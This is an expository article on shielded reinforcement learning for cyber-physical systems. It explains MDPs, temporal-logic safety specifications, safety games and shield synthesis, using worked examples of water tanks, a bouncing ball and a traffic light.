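# Shielded reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems

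## Controllers that must be both safe and efficient

Shielded reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error while a second component, the shield, blocks every action that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. It grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Many of its applications are cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by software, such as a pump, a power converter or a car. According to the *cyber physical systems* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), computation and physics together determine how such a system behaves.

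*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once a second, the software reads the water level and opens or closes the inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second, and between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second whatever the controller does. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that the designers do not know beforehand.

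The controller of this tank must meet a hard requirement and a soft one. The hard requirement is that the level always stays within its bounds, so a controller that lets the tank overflow even once has failed, however little energy it used. The soft requirement is to keep energy use low, which a controller can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Safety and efficiency usually conflict. In *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, Cassez, Jessen and colleagues studied an industrial relative of the tank for the company Hydac Electronics. A pump feeds oil into a pressurised accumulator, and a machine consumes the oil in a twenty-second cycle. The volume must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, but should be as low as possible within those bounds, because more oil means higher pressure, more work for the pump and faster wear. For two seconds of each cycle, the machine draws about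 2.5 litres per second, while the pump delivers only 2.2. Consumption can also run 0.1 litres per second above its nominal rate, so even with the pump on throughout, the accumulator needs a reserve of 0.8 litres above the minimum when the peak begins. A good controller keeps the reserve close to this level, because a larger one wastes energy and a smaller one risks a violation.

### Decisions, costs and learning

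Deciding which controller is best requires a model that defines "best". The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. When the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the reward function gives a number for that step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For the tank, the state contains the level, the pump's setting and the time since the last switch.

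A policy is a rule that gives the controller's action in each state. One policy that Hydac had considered turns the pump on when the oil falls to a lower threshold and off when it reaches an upper threshold. It is easy to build, but it does not use the timing of the machine's cycle.

Running a policy once produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and running it again produces a different one, since the transitions are random. The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return, written $J(\pi)$, in which each reward counts for a little less than the one before:

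$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\bigr], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all runs that the policy and the transition probabilities can produce, weighted by their probability. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite if the rewards are bounded. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one decision per second, a reward one minute away counts for about 55 per cent of its value, and a reward ten minutes away for about a quarter of one per cent. An optimal policy maximizes $J$. If the problem is stated in terms of costs, such as energy use, the reward is minus the cost.

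If the transition probabilities and rewards are known and the states are few, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy directly. Reinforcement learning is used in the other cases. The learner observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and the next state, adjusts its policy, and repeats this over many episodes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the balance the learner has to strike between exploration, trying actions to gather information about them, and exploitation, taking the action that has worked best so far. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, which extends the method to problems with far too many states for a table. The learner can work from the heater's measured energy bill without a model of how energy use depends on the level.

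### Continuous physics, jumps and noise

Unlike the textbook MDP, which has finitely many states and moves in steps, a real tank has infinitely many states and changes continuously. Its level $v$ is a real number that follows the differential equation $dv/dt = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$ between two decisions.

The second difficulty is milder because the controller acts only at fixed intervals, so one can solve the differential equations over a single interval and keep only the result. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) does this for an oscillator with two state variables. Over a control period of 1.2 time units, the solution is the current state multiplied by a fixed matrix. For the tank, if the flows stay constant over the period, the new level is the old level plus the period times the inflow minus the outflow,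 with the subtraction done first.

Many systems also change in sudden jumps, as when a consumer opens a tap and the outflow goes from nothing to a litre per second, or when a converter's switch flips. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models such systems as hybrid Markov decision processes, which combine continuous motion, jumps and randomness with a controller that acts periodically. Its example is a ball that the controller has to keep bouncing. In the air, the ball follows the ordinary equations of free fall. When it reaches the ground, its velocity changes sign and loses a random 3 to 15 per cent. Every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit has a cost of 1 and affects the ball only if it is at least 4 metres up.

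One step of the hybrid MDP then goes as follows. The controller picks an action, which may change the state at once, as a hit changes the velocity. The physics runs for 0.1 seconds, perhaps with a bounce at some instant in between. The state at the end is the one in which the controller decides again. Since the bounce is random, the outcome is a probability density $T(s,a)$ over next states, and the sum over next states in an ordinary MDP becomes an integral. Brorholt and colleagues add up costs without a discount until the run reaches a goal state, for instance the end of 120 seconds. The expected cost of a policy from any state $s$ outside the goal is

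$$E_{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \int T(s,a)(s')\,\bigl(C(s,a,s') + E_{\pi}(s')\bigr)\,ds',$$

and it is zero at the goal. Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $C$ is the cost of the step. In words: the cost to be expected from here is the cost of the next step plus the cost to be expected from wherever that step ends, averaged over everything that can happen.

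Jumps make such a system hard to analyse because neighbouring states can have quite different futures. For example, a hit affects a ball at 4.01 metres but not one at 3.99 metres. No algorithm can analyse these systems exactly, even under severe restrictions on the model, and this limitation shapes most techniques for computing shields for them.

### Stating the hard demand in temporal logic

Expected cost is an average over runs, but the hard demand applies to each run separately, so it has to be stated in another language. Shielding mostly uses linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. A formula in this logic is true or false of a single run, which is a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "level < 100" or "on" either hold or fail. Four operators refer to time. $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next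 step, $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ that it holds at every step from now on, $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ that it holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ that $\psi$ holds now or at some later step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

For the tank, the bounds on the level are

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100).$$

This is an invariant, a requirement of the form "always stay in this set of states", and a glance at the present level settles whether it holds now. The switching rule is different:

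$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{on} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{off}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{off} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{off})\bigr).$$

If the pump is on at one step and off at the next, it must stay off for the following two steps, which makes three seconds in all. A second formula with "on" and "off" exchanged covers the opposite switch. No set of water levels can express this rule, because whether the pump may switch now depends on when it last switched. Adding the number of seconds since the last switch to the state solves this problem. A premature switch then leads to an error state, and the rule also becomes an invariant, which is that the system never enters the error state.

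The two rules have to be enforced together. Suppose the level is 95 litres and the controller turns the pump on. This breaks neither rule immediately, but the pump must now run for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may come in and perhaps none will go out. The controller may then have no way to keep both rules, so the mistake was turning the pump on, seconds before either rule is broken.

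Both tank rules are safety specifications, in a technical sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, helped to fix. A property $P$ is a set of infinite runs, those that satisfy it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. Every violation thus shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. An overflow is like that. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out:

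$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

with $\alpha$ ranging over all finite runs. "At some point the tank is more than half full", or $\mathbf{F}(\text{level} > 50)$, is of this kind, since after any number of disappointing hours the level may still rise. A deadline changes the classification. "The tank is more than half full within ten minutes" is a safety property, because after ten minutes the record decides the matter.

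Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Keep the pump on until the level reaches 50 litres" combines the safety property "never turn the pump off before the level reaches 50" with the liveness property "the level reaches 50 eventually". A component that works by blocking actions is naturally suited to enforcing the safety part, since a violation happens at a definite moment and the component can act before it. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can support a liveness requirement only under further assumptions, by keeping the system out of states from which it can no longer reach the goal. Their example is a delivery drone that must not drain its battery on the way.

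### What learning and synthesis each lack

Reinforcement learning is good at finding efficient controllers but doesn't guarantee that they are safe. During training, the learner has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of them will be harmful. After training, the policy performs well on average but may still fail disastrously in rare cases. In the bouncing-ball example, Brorholt and colleagues set a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest. If a policy fails once in ten thousand runs, this raises its expected penalty by only 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for one hit. Their software learned a near-optimal policy that needed about 48 hits in 120 seconds but was not safe.

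Simulating the finished controller many times does not prove it safe either. Hydac's engineers designed a more elaborate controller for the oil pump and saw no unsafe behaviour in simulation. Cassez and colleagues found that a simplified form of the controller's strategy is unsafe in the long run when consumption is noisy.

Controller synthesis starts from a specification and automatically constructs a machine that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive, a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1962. It treats the environment as an opponent. Any outflow between 0 and 1 litre per second may occur, at the worst possible moment, and the controller must still keep the tank within its bounds. This worst-case assumption provides the safety guarantee but gives little basis for making the controller efficient. The opponent's moves have no probabilities, so there is no average performance to optimise, and a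 controller that keeps the tank at 90 litres is as acceptable as one that keeps it at 10.

Synthesis can sometimes minimise cost as well. Cassez and colleagues had their synthesis tool minimise the accumulated oil volume over one cycle, in a simplified model with rounded times and volumes, and then measured performance under random noise by simulation. This was possible because the consumption cycle was known in advance and the cost was a simple function of the volume. The tool could not have done the same for the hot-water tank, because nobody has written down a formula for its heating cost.

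Shielding combines the two methods, using synthesis for safety and learning for efficiency. Before learning starts, synthesis uses the safety specification and a model of the process to compute a set $\mathcal{S}(s)$ of allowed actions for each state $s$. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ among those that always choose from $\mathcal{S}(s)$. (In another arrangement, the learner chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices.) Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, likewise describe the aim of safe reinforcement learning as finding an optimal policy among those that satisfy the safety constraints. When the tank is nearly full, the shield removes the action "on"; at middling levels it allows both actions, and the learner learns from experience which level is cheapest to heat. The shield's model therefore needs only the facts that affect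 safety, such as the limits on the flows, and can leave out the heater. But the guarantee depends on those facts being correct. If the pump can deliver 3 litres per second and the model assumes 2, the tank can overflow even with the shield in place.

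## From a temporal-logic specification to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the set $\mathcal{S}(s)$ of allowed actions for every state by first turning the temporal-logic formula into an automaton. They combine the automaton with a coarse finite model of the plant to form a game against the environment. They then find the states from which the controller can win this game and allow exactly the actions that keep the system among those states. The game for their hot-water tank has 602 states, which is too many to work through by hand, so the example here uses a smaller tank.

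The level of the smaller tank is a whole number, and levels 1 to 7 are safe. In each step the level rises by 1 or 2 if the pump is on, and falls by 0 or 1 if the pump is off. After a switch, the pump must keep its new setting for one more step.

### Turning the formula into an automaton

In linear temporal logic, the specification of the small tank is

$$\mathbf{G}(1 \le \text{level} \le 7) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{off} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{on}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{on}\bigr) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{on} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{off}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{off}\bigr).$$

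A safety automaton reads a run one step at a time and enters an error state if the run violates the formula. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a set $\Sigma$ of letters, a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ and a set $F \subseteq Q$ of safe states. Each letter describes one step of the run, here the level and the pump setting. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton stays in $F$ forever.

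One can build the automaton by tracking which of the formula's requirements are still pending. Suppose the pump has been off for a while. If it stays off, there is no new requirement. If it goes on, the middle part of the formula requires it to be on at the next step too, after which the requirement lapses. So the automaton needs four safe states, called "off, free", "on, locked", "on, free" and "off, locked". From a free state, the pump may keep its setting, which leaves the state unchanged, or switch, which leads to the locked state for the new setting. From a locked state, it must keep its setting, which leads to the free state for that setting. Switching from a locked state leads to the error state, as does a level outside 1 to 7.

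The automaton for the hot-water tank, where each setting must last at least three seconds, has six safe states. Each of the two settings needs one state for the first second, one for the next, and one for all later time.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) shows how to construct, for any safety formula, a deterministic automaton that recognises its bad prefixes, the finite beginnings of runs that violate the formula however they continue. The automaton must be deterministic because the shield has to know its state at every moment without guessing how the run will continue. In the worst case, the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It can be hard to decide whether a formula expresses a safety property, but a simple sufficient condition is that $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{X}$ are the only temporal operators left after all negations have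 been pushed down to the basic statements. The formulas for both tanks meet this condition.

The automaton's states summarize the past, and how much of the past a shield has to store depends on the rule. A car's speed depends on its last two positions, its acceleration on the last three, and the $k$-th derivative of its position on the last $k+1$. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) proved in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a shield enforcing a limit on the $k$-th derivative needs to store only the last $k$ positions, since the candidate next position supplies the missing one, and that in general fewer are not enough.

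### A finite model of the plant

The automaton rejects a run that reaches level 8, but it doesn't describe how the tank gets there. To act in time, the shield needs a model of which levels can follow which. Alshiekh and colleagues call this model an abstraction and write it as a second safety automaton, which reads the same letters and enters its own error state when the plant does something the model excludes.

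For the small tank, the abstraction has one state for each level. From level $v$ the possible next levels are

$$v+1 \text{ or } v+2 \text{ with the pump on}, \qquad v-1 \text{ or } v \text{ with the pump off}.$$

Worst-case synthesis uses a model without probabilities, so a rise of 2 counts the same whether it happens every other step or once a year.

The abstraction of the hot-water tank has a hundred states, each representing a one-litre interval. An observer function $f$ maps each of the real tank's infinitely many states to a label from a finite set, and the shield uses only the labels. Finding the right transitions between such intervals is easy for a tank but hard for most physical systems. The section on shields for continuous and hybrid dynamics covers that problem.

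### The safety game

The two automata run in parallel, so each state of the combined system is a pair of a level and a state of the specification automaton, such as (4; off, free). The small tank has seven safe levels and four safe automaton states, which give 28 safe pairs. A single error state represents all the other pairs.

On these pairs the controller plays a game against the environment. In each round the controller chooses "on" or "off", and the environment then chooses the next level from those that the abstraction permits. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of pairs that can result when the controller takes action $a$ in pair $s$. For example,

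$$\mathrm{Post}\bigl((4;\text{off, free}),\,\text{on}\bigr) = \{(5;\text{on, locked}),\ (6;\text{on, locked})\}.$$

The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state, and the environment wins otherwise. A game with this winning condition is a safety game.

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata of the hot-water tank in the same way. The six states of the specification automaton and the hundred states of the abstraction form 600 pairs, to which they add an error state and a "paradise" state, for a total of 602. The paradise state covers all situations in which the abstraction has reached its own error state, meaning that the real plant has behaved in a way the model excludes. The controller wins automatically from there, because it can only be asked to win against environments that conform to the model. If every impossible event counted as a loss, the environment could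 always win by making the water level jump to 150 litres.

### The winning region

Some safe pairs are already lost. At (6; on, locked) the level is within its bounds, but the pump must stay on for another step and the level may rise to 8. The winning region $W$ is the set of pairs from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. One computes it by starting from all safe pairs and repeatedly deleting those in which every action may lead outside the set that is left:

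$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i \;:\; \exists a\;\; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}.$$

Here $F$ is the set of safe pairs of the game. The condition on $a$ describes the controllable predecessors of a set, which *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) defines as the states from which a player can force the play into the set in one step.

The iteration ends because $F$ is finite. Every round either deletes at least one pair or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will. So there are at most as many rounds as there are safe pairs. The final set satisfies the fixed-point equation

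$$W = \{\, s \in F \;:\; \exists a\;\; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

The empty set also satisfies this equation, so the equation alone does not determine $W$. The winning region is the largest solution. The iteration finds this solution because it starts with every pair and deletes only those that cannot belong to any solution.

The final set $W$ contains exactly the pairs from which the controller can avoid the error state forever. From any pair in $W$, the controller has an action that keeps it in $W$ whatever the environment does, so it never has to leave. From a pair removed in round $i$, the environment can answer every action by moving to the error state or to a pair removed in an earlier round. By repeating this, it reaches the error state within $i$ steps.

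On the small tank the computation is short. The first round deletes three of the 28 pairs:

- (7; on, locked), because the pump must stay on and the level rises to 8 or 9;
- (6; on, locked), because the level may rise to 8;
- (1; off, locked), because the pump must stay off and the level may fall to 0.

All other pairs remain. At (7; on, free), for instance, the controller can switch the pump off, and the level will be 6 or 7. At (1; off, free), it can switch the pump on, and the level will be 2 or 3.

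In the second round, switching on at (4; off, free) or (5; off, free) may now lead to a deleted pair, as may switching off at (2; on, free). These three pairs each lose that action but keep their other one, so the round deletes no pairs and the iteration stops with 25.

A shield does not always exist. Suppose only levels 1 to 4 are safe. The first round again deletes three pairs, those with the pump locked on at levels 3 and 4 and locked off at level 1. The second round deletes (1; off, free), which now has no good action, because staying off may empty the tank and switching on may bring the level to 3 with the pump locked on, and then to 5. The controller then can't let the level fall from 2, so (2; off, free) goes in the third round, and (3; off, free) in the fourth. After five rounds none of the 16 safe pairs remains, so no controller can keep this tank safe. Könighofer and colleagues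 note in their survey that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement where possible. For this tank one more level would be enough, since a shield exists for levels 1 to 5.

If every round rechecks every pair, the work can grow with the square of the number of pairs. A better algorithm keeps a list of newly deleted pairs and rechecks only their predecessors, so the total time is proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game graph. Cano and colleagues use this kind of backward propagation in their synthesis procedure. Solving the game is therefore fast for a given graph, but the size of the graph is a problem because it multiplies with every variable added to the model.

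### Reading off the shield

Given the winning region, the shield is a matter of looking up successors:

$$\mathcal{S}(s) = \{\, a \;:\; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

For the small tank, the allowed settings in the free states are as follows. In the locked states the pump simply keeps its setting.

| Level | Pump off and free to switch | Pump on and free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on |
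| 2 | on, off | on |
| 3 | on, off | on, off |
| 4 | off | on, off |
| 5 | off | on, off |
| 6 | off | off |
| 7 | off | off |

Every entry assumes the worst-case change in level. With the pump off and free, staying off is safe from level 2 upwards, because the level may fall by 1 and the tank must not be empty. Switching on leads to a state with the pump locked on, which is winning up to level 5. Since the level may rise by 2 in that step, switching on is safe up to level 3. With the pump on and free, keeping it on is safe up to level 5. Switching off is safe from level 3 upwards, because the level may fall by 1 and must be at least 2 when the pump is locked off.

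Level 4 with the pump off shows why a shield has to look more than one step ahead. If the controller switches the pump on, the next level is 5 or 6. Both are safe, so a component that checked only the next state would allow the action. But if the level is 6, the pump is still locked on, and the following level is 7 or 8. The shield can't prevent this at level 6, so it has to refuse the switch at level 4. If the pump is already on at level 4, the shield allows both settings, because a pump that has been on for long enough can be switched off at level 6.

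The shield of the hot-water tank works the same way with larger numbers. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres and makes it open when the level gets too low. Alshiekh and colleagues print part of the game, including a state in which the level is between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open long enough to be allowed to close. Closing it would be harmless if the outflow were small, but the valve would then have to stay closed for three seconds and the tank could run dry, so the shield removes that action.

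A pre-shield passes the whole set $\mathcal{S}(s)$ to the learner. A post-shield uses the same winning region but outputs one action. It forwards the learner's choice $a$ if $a \in \mathcal{S}(s)$. Otherwise it replaces $a$ with an action from $\mathcal{S}(s)$, which the designer may choose arbitrarily but must keep the same for that situation.

The shield obtained from $W$ is the most permissive one. Cano and colleagues describe a strategy as a function that maps each history to a set of permitted actions. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and permits only safe runs. It is maximally permissive if it also permits every run that any winning strategy permits. For a safety game, $\mathcal{S}$ is maximally permissive. An action outside $\mathcal{S}(s)$ may lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation, so no winning strategy can permit it. The controller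 can choose freely among the actions in $\mathcal{S}(s)$ at every step, because each leads to a state where safe actions are again available. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the maximally permissive strategy of a safety game is also unique and depends only on the game's current state.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, studied parity games, whose winning conditions can also express requirements such as "the pump is on infinitely often". These games may have no winning strategy that includes the behaviour of all the others. For example, the pump may stay off for ten steps or a thousand, but a strategy that permits every finite delay also permits the pump to stay off forever. Requirements of this kind therefore need different methods.

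### The theorem and its condition

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built in this way is correct under two conditions. Let the plant be an MDP with observer function $f$. First, the abstraction must contain every transition that the plant can make, meaning that for every run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ of the plant, the abstraction automaton stays in its safe states while it reads the labels $f(s_0), f(s_1), \dots$ and the actions. Second, the game must start in its winning region. Every run of the shielded plant then satisfies the specification, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.

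The proof is by induction on the steps of the play. The play starts in $W$. Whenever it is in $W$, some action leads back into $W$ for every observation that the model permits, so $\mathcal{S}(s)$ is not empty, and any allowed action the learner takes keeps the play in $W$. A play in $W$ can reach the specification's error state only after the abstraction has reached its own error state, which the condition on the abstraction rules out. The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the tank is equally safe if the learner is untrained, badly trained or malicious.

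Without the condition, the proof does not extend from the model to the plant. If the small tank's pump sometimes adds 3 in one step but the model's maximum is 2, the shield still allows the controller to switch the pump on at level 3. The level may then rise to 6, and to 9 after the second step that the switching rule requires.

If the model instead contains transitions that the real tank never makes, the shield remains safe but restricts the learner more than necessary. With a rise of 1 to 3 in the model, a shield still exists, but with the pump off it allows a switch to "on" only at level 1 and forces "off" at every other level. The learner then has a choice only at levels 3 and 4 with the pump on. If the model has a rise of up to 4, the winning region is empty. Whoever builds the abstraction should therefore err on the side of too many transitions, but each unnecessary one can take away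 actions that the learner might have used to save energy.

The shield interferes as little as possible only among shields that are safe for every plant that fits the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever the shield bars an action, there is an MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. They construct this MDP by making all successors that the abstraction permits equally likely. There, switching the pump on at level 4 makes the tank overflow with probability one quarter, the chance that the level rises by 2 twice in a row. The real pump may never deliver 2 in two consecutive steps, in which case switching it on at level 4 would be safe and the shield bars it unnecessarily. A more precise abstraction would permit a less restrictive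 shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, telling safe actions from unsafe ones requires some knowledge of the environment. In simulated worlds, the model can sometimes be generated automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a grid-world environment with a single function call, then computes a shield from the model and a safety property. To model a physical tank, someone has to find out how much the pump can deliver.

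### Where shields came from

The aim of restricting a machine no more than its specification requires predates shielding. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, from the 1980s, constructs a supervisor that disables some of a plant's events but leaves it as much freedom as the specification permits. Shields in the present sense come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed circuits that are too complex to verify, or that come from another company without their source code. It proposed attaching a small component to the circuit's output that corrects the output whenever it is about to violate one of a few critical properties.

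The shield had to meet two requirements. The first was correctness, which means that the circuit and the shield together always satisfy the specified properties. Correctness alone is easy to achieve. For example, if a highway and a farm road cross at a traffic light, the two roads must never have green at the same time. A shield that ignored the controller and always showed red to both roads would be correct but useless. The second requirement was therefore minimum interference, which means that the shield may deviate from the circuit's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. This lets the circuit keep all the useful behaviour that the specification leaves out.

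Their example has two more rules. Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The last rule creates a difficulty that does not arise in the tank example. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to both roads. The shield can correct this to red for both, or to green for the farm road only. It cannot identify which of these the controller should have given, but the answer determines which outputs count as errors in the next step. Bloem and colleagues let the shield track all the possibilities and discard those that later outputs rule out. An output counts as a second error only if it is inconsistent with every remaining possibility.

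Minimum interference is formalised by requiring the shield to be $k$-stabilising, meaning that after an error by the circuit, it deviates from the circuit's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps. If a second error occurs during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations. The game's state can include a counter from $k$ down to 0, so finding such a shield again means solving a safety game. The tool starts with $k=1$ and increases $k$ until the game has a winning strategy.

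Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in a traffic-light controller that made it switch green directly from the farm road to the highway in rare situations. The synthesised shield showed red to both roads for one step and agreed with the controller again in the next. Keeping the farm road green for that step would also have been correct, but would have required a second deviation. Synthesis took a fraction of a second. For a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, the tool found shields for six of nine combinations of properties. It ran out of time after an hour on the other three, although their automata had no more than 23 states. Following all possibilities at once takes a lot of computation, and the proven time bound is exponential in the number of states of the specification.

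Shields for reinforcement learning don't have to guess in this way. After every step they observe the state of the plant and know which action it received, so they can judge each action separately and don't need the number $k$. But they do need the abstraction. The game of Bloem and colleagues contains only the properties, and the environment may choose any input at any time. That is reasonable for an approaching ambulance, but if the environment could choose any level in a tank, it would choose 8 immediately and no shield could exist.

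*Shield synthesis*, a later journal paper by Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), found that many safety-critical systems have no finite $k$ within which recovery can be guaranteed, because some circuit behaviour can keep the shield deviating forever. For these cases it introduced admissible shields, which choose the correction that ends soonest if the circuit's later outputs turn out to be favourable. The paper also describes a shield for a human operator who plans missions for unmanned aircraft. This shield gives the operator a list of safe options before each decision, as a pre-shield does for a learner.

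## Shields for continuous and hybrid dynamics

The small tank has seven safe levels and a short list of successors for each, but a bouncing ball has infinitely many heights and velocities, and its next state depends on free fall, a possible bounce and a random loss of speed. To compute a shield for the ball, Brorholt and colleagues divide its state space into finitely many cells and solve the safety game on the cells. The main difficulty is determining which cells can follow which. No algorithm does this exactly for hybrid systems in general, and the choice of approximation determines whether the shield can still be proved safe.

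### The hybrid MDP in full

A hybrid MDP consists of a bounded state space $X \subseteq \mathbb{R}^k$, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a control period $P$, a cost function, a set of goal states, a density $N(s,a)$ and a stochastic hybrid system. The density $N(s,a)$ gives the states that can result at the very moment when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The stochastic hybrid system governs the rest of the period and has three parts:

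- the flow $F(t,s)$, which is the state that $s$ turns into after time $t$ if no jump happens;
- the delay density $\mu(s)$, which gives the time until the next jump;
- the jump density $\eta(s)$, which gives the states where a jump from $s$ can land.

The state of the ball is a pair $(p,v)$ of height and upward velocity, with flow $F(t,(p,v)) = (p + vt - 4.905t^2,\; v - 9.81t)$. The bounce is the only jump, so $\mu$ assigns probability 1 to the time of impact, $(v + \sqrt{v^2 + 19.62p})/9.81$. The bounce multiplies the velocity by a random factor between $-0.97$ and $-0.85$. The density $N$ describes the hit. When the ball is at 4 metres or higher, a hit sends it down at exactly 4 m/s if it was falling more slowly than that, and at a random speed between $0.9v+4$ and $v+4$ if it was rising at speed $v$. The controller fails if the ball is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no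 more than 1 m/s.

Let $\Delta^t(s)$ be the density of the state after time $t$, starting from $s$. Either no jump happens in that time, or a first jump happens at some time $u$ and the process starts afresh from wherever it lands:

$$\Delta^{t}(s)(s') = \Bigl(1-\int_0^{t}\mu(s)(u)\,du\Bigr)\,\delta_{F(t,s)}(s') + \int_0^{t}\mu(s)(u)\int_X \eta(F(u,s))(r)\,\Delta^{t-u}(r)(s')\,dr\,du .$$

Here $\delta_x$ puts all the probability on the point $x$. The recursion is well defined if the number of jumps within the period has an upper limit. The transition density of the whole step is then

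$$T(s,a)(s') = \int_X N(s,a)(r)\,\Delta^{P}(r)(s')\,dr .$$

Suppose the ball is 0.2 metres up, falling at 4 m/s, and the controller doesn't hit it. It reaches the ground after 0.047 seconds at 4.46 m/s and rebounds at between 3.79 and 4.33 m/s. At the end of the 0.1-second period, its state lies on a short line from 0.186 metres and 3.28 m/s to 0.215 metres and 3.81 m/s. One state therefore has a continuum of possible successors, and a shield must account for all of them.

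### The game on cells

The grid method divides $X$ into boxes of equal size, the cells. Write $[s]$ for the cell that contains $s$. Under action $a$ there is an edge from cell $c$ to every cell that some state in $c$ can reach within one period. As with the tank, write $\mathrm{Post}(c,a)$ for the set of these successors:

$$\mathrm{Post}(c,a) = \{\, [s'] \;:\; s \in c,\; T(s,a)(s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The cells and edges form a finite safety game like the one in the tank example. A cell is safe only if it lies entirely inside the set $\varphi$ of safe states. The iteration from the tank example yields the winning region $W$, and in state $s$ the shield allows the actions $a$ with $\mathrm{Post}([s],a) \subseteq W$.

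Brorholt and colleagues state the theorem that justifies working with cells instead of states: if a policy is safe on the cells, then the policy that takes, in each state, the action chosen for that state's cell is safe on the states. In any run $s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots$, each step has positive density, so there is an edge from $[s_i]$ to $[s_{i+1}]$. The cells visited therefore form a play of the finite game. Since the policy is safe on the cells, every cell in that play lies inside $\varphi$, and so does every $s_i$. The proof uses no information about $T$ except whether it is positive.

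The theorem covers only the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ at which the controller decides, not the time in between. Suppose the ball also had to stay below 5 metres. A ball at 4.99 metres, rising at 0.49 m/s, reaches 5.002 metres and is back at 4.99 metres after 0.1 seconds, so a shield that checks only the decision instants misses the violation. Brorholt (2022) notes in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a student thesis that preceded the paper, that the ball may pass through an unsafe square as long as it does not end up in one. A modeller can fix this by adding a state that the system enters on any violation and never leaves, so that the violation can still be detected at the next decision.

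The converse of the theorem is false, since a system may have a safe policy even when its grid has none. The thesis illustrates this with a walker who must cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast step covers between 0.13 and 0.21 and takes between 0.01 and 0.09 time units. Even in the worst case, eight fast steps cover 1.04 in 0.72 time units, so a walker who always goes fast arrives in time.

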